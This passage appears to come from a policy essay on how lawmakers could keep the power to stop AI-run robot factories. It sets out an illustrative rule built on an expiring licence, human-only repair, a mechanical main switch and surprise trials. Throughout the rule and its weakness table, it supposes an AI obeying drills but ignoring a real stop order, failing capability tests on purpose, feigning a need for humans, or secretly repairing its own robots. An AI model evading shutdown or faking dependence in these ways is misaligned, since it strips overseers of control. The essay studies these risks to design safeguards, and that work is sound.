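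The companies later grew mostly outside San Francisco. Postmates received the city's first permit in August 2019, but its robot business, which became Serve Robotics, built up its commercial service in Los Angeles. Starship expanded on university campuses, beginning with George Mason University in Virginia in January 2019. San Francisco issued permits only for testing, so no company could run a commercial delivery service there under those rules. Starship might have chosen campuses anyway, because they have wide paths and many potential customers.

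The operator requirement would be very expensive in a factory. If one person could stay within 30 feet of three robots, the example factory would need 334 operators on every shift. The code also does not specifically require the operator to be able to stop a robot, although applicants must explain how to bring one to a complete stop.

San Francisco's politicians have continued to favour human operators. In 2025 the city's Board of Supervisors urged the state to pass AB 33, the bill on driverless deliveries that later stalled. The board called it "an appropriate balance" between developing the technology and protecting the public.

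### Requiring the power to stop

A legislature could also let the owner choose the machines and staffing, and require only that people be able to stop the facility within a set time. The owner might comply with a main switch, an expiring licence or a team of operators, whichever was cheapest. Lawmakers would not have to revise the rule every time robots improved.

Montana came close to adopting such a rule in its Right to Compute Act of 2025. The Act mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers. The state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A limit on a factory's computing power would therefore be hard to defend there. A separate section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls.

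As passed, that section requires only a risk management policy. It omits the original duty to ensure that people could take back control within a reasonable time, so a company could write a good policy and still have no way to stop its AI.

The original clause would have been better, but it was vague about time. OpenAI can halt a model in 35 seconds, while the example factory's licence takes up to 7 days to expire, and an owner might call either delay reasonable. California's new law on driverless taxis, SB 1246, sets a specific limit. It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when an autonomous vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. Officials can enforce the 30-minute limit by timing the obstruction,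 without knowing anything about the vehicle's software.

The Montana bill also called for a return to human control, which is harder than a shutdown. A company needs people who can run a power station or waterworks by hand, and they will lose the skill if they never practise. A return to human control is worth requiring where a sudden stop could leave hospitals without electricity, but for most factories it would be enough to stop the machines.

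A regulator could test the power to stop with unannounced drills. If each drill stopped the example factory for a full day, one drill a year would reduce its annual output by about 0.3%. But a drill shows only that the machines stop when stopping does not strongly conflict with the AI's goals. An AI with the goal of continuing to run could obey every drill and ignore the first real order. A required power to stop therefore needs to be backed by something the machines cannot do without.

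### An illustrative rule for the example factory

The text below is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it. It applies a capability test and then requires several human inputs.

1. **Trigger.** This rule covers any facility with at least 100 robots that can produce goods for 24 hours without human help, ignoring pauses in which the machines only wait for approval. Linked sites count as one facility.
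2. **Required inputs.**
   - **Licence.** Two public officials must both sign an operating licence, which lasts 7 days from its date of issue. The robots and the servers that direct them must stop safely within an hour of its expiry.
   - **Repair.** Only licensed people may repair the robots, their charging system and the servers.
   - **Presence.** A trained person who can reach the main switch must be on site at all times.
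3. **Buffers.** The facility may not hold unused licences or any power source that the main switch does not control. Licensed technicians must keep the spare parts for the charging system and servers off site.
4. **Review.** Twice a year, the regulator must withhold each input as a trial. If the facility runs just as well without one, its owner may not add robots until the regulator has approved a replacement input that passes the trial.

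The example factory has 1,000 robots that can easily run for a day without help, so the rule would cover it. The owner could not avoid the trigger by making the robots pause every 23 hours until someone pressed a button, because such pauses do not count under the test.

| Clause | Weakness it addresses | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Owners weaken each robot or split a fleet between companies | An AI could deliberately fail the 24-hour test, and truly separate sites with 99 robots each would escape |
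| **Licence** | A refusal to repair takes years to stop a factory, and a stop command may never arrive | Someone could remove the lock, or bribe or threaten both officials |
| **Repair** | The machines do not physically need a licence | Robots that learned to do repairs could break the rule secretly |
| **Presence** | The licence may take 7 days to expire | The person might be unwilling to use the switch, or unable to reach it |
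| **Buffers** | Stocks and backup power delay a shutdown | The owner could install a second charging system as protection against accidents |
| **Review** | Human inputs become nominal as machines improve | An AI could pretend to need people during the trial |

The buffer clause does not limit the factory's 90-day stock of ordinary spare parts because reducing it would have little effect. Even if the robots could fit the parts themselves, cutting the stock to 30 days would mean that half the robots had failed only about two months sooner, after 3.2 years instead of 3.4. Unused licences would matter much more, since each would add a week to the longest delay.

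Both requirements would be inexpensive to test. To test the licence, the officials would let it expire, inspectors would check that all 1,000 robots had stopped within the hour, and the officials would then sign a new one. To test the need for human repair, the technicians would stay at home for two weeks. At the usual breakdown rate, about eight robots should be broken when the technicians return. If breakdowns happen at random, the chance of none in two weeks is about 1 in 2,000, so inspectors who found every robot working would have good reason to suspect that the robots were repairing one another.

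If the eight robots stayed broken during the trial, that would prove much less. The AI would detect the trial from the technicians' absence and could leave the robots broken until it was over. Inspectors should also check the repair records between trials. If the technicians had fixed only 50 robots in a year and the whole fleet was still running, either the robots had become more reliable or something else was repairing them.

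The review clause stops the fleet from growing as soon as an input fails its trial, even if the regulator is slow to find a replacement. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the human roles real. Machines may eventually be able to provide every physical input for themselves, which would make the freeze permanent. Owners would lobby hardest against the clause at that point, because they would have the most to gain from expanding.

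A review also helps with dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group Pause AI, praised San Mateo County for taking such dangers seriously. But she told ABC7 San Francisco that it was hard to anticipate what could go wrong, which is why her group wants to pause development of the most advanced AI instead.

Requiring several inputs helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of defeating each of the licence lock, the main switch and the need for human repair. If the three are independent, its chance of defeating all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If the lock and the switch both run on the factory's computer network, and one successful attack would disable both, the chance rises to 4%. The main switch should therefore cut the power mechanically, without relying on any computer that the AI can reach.
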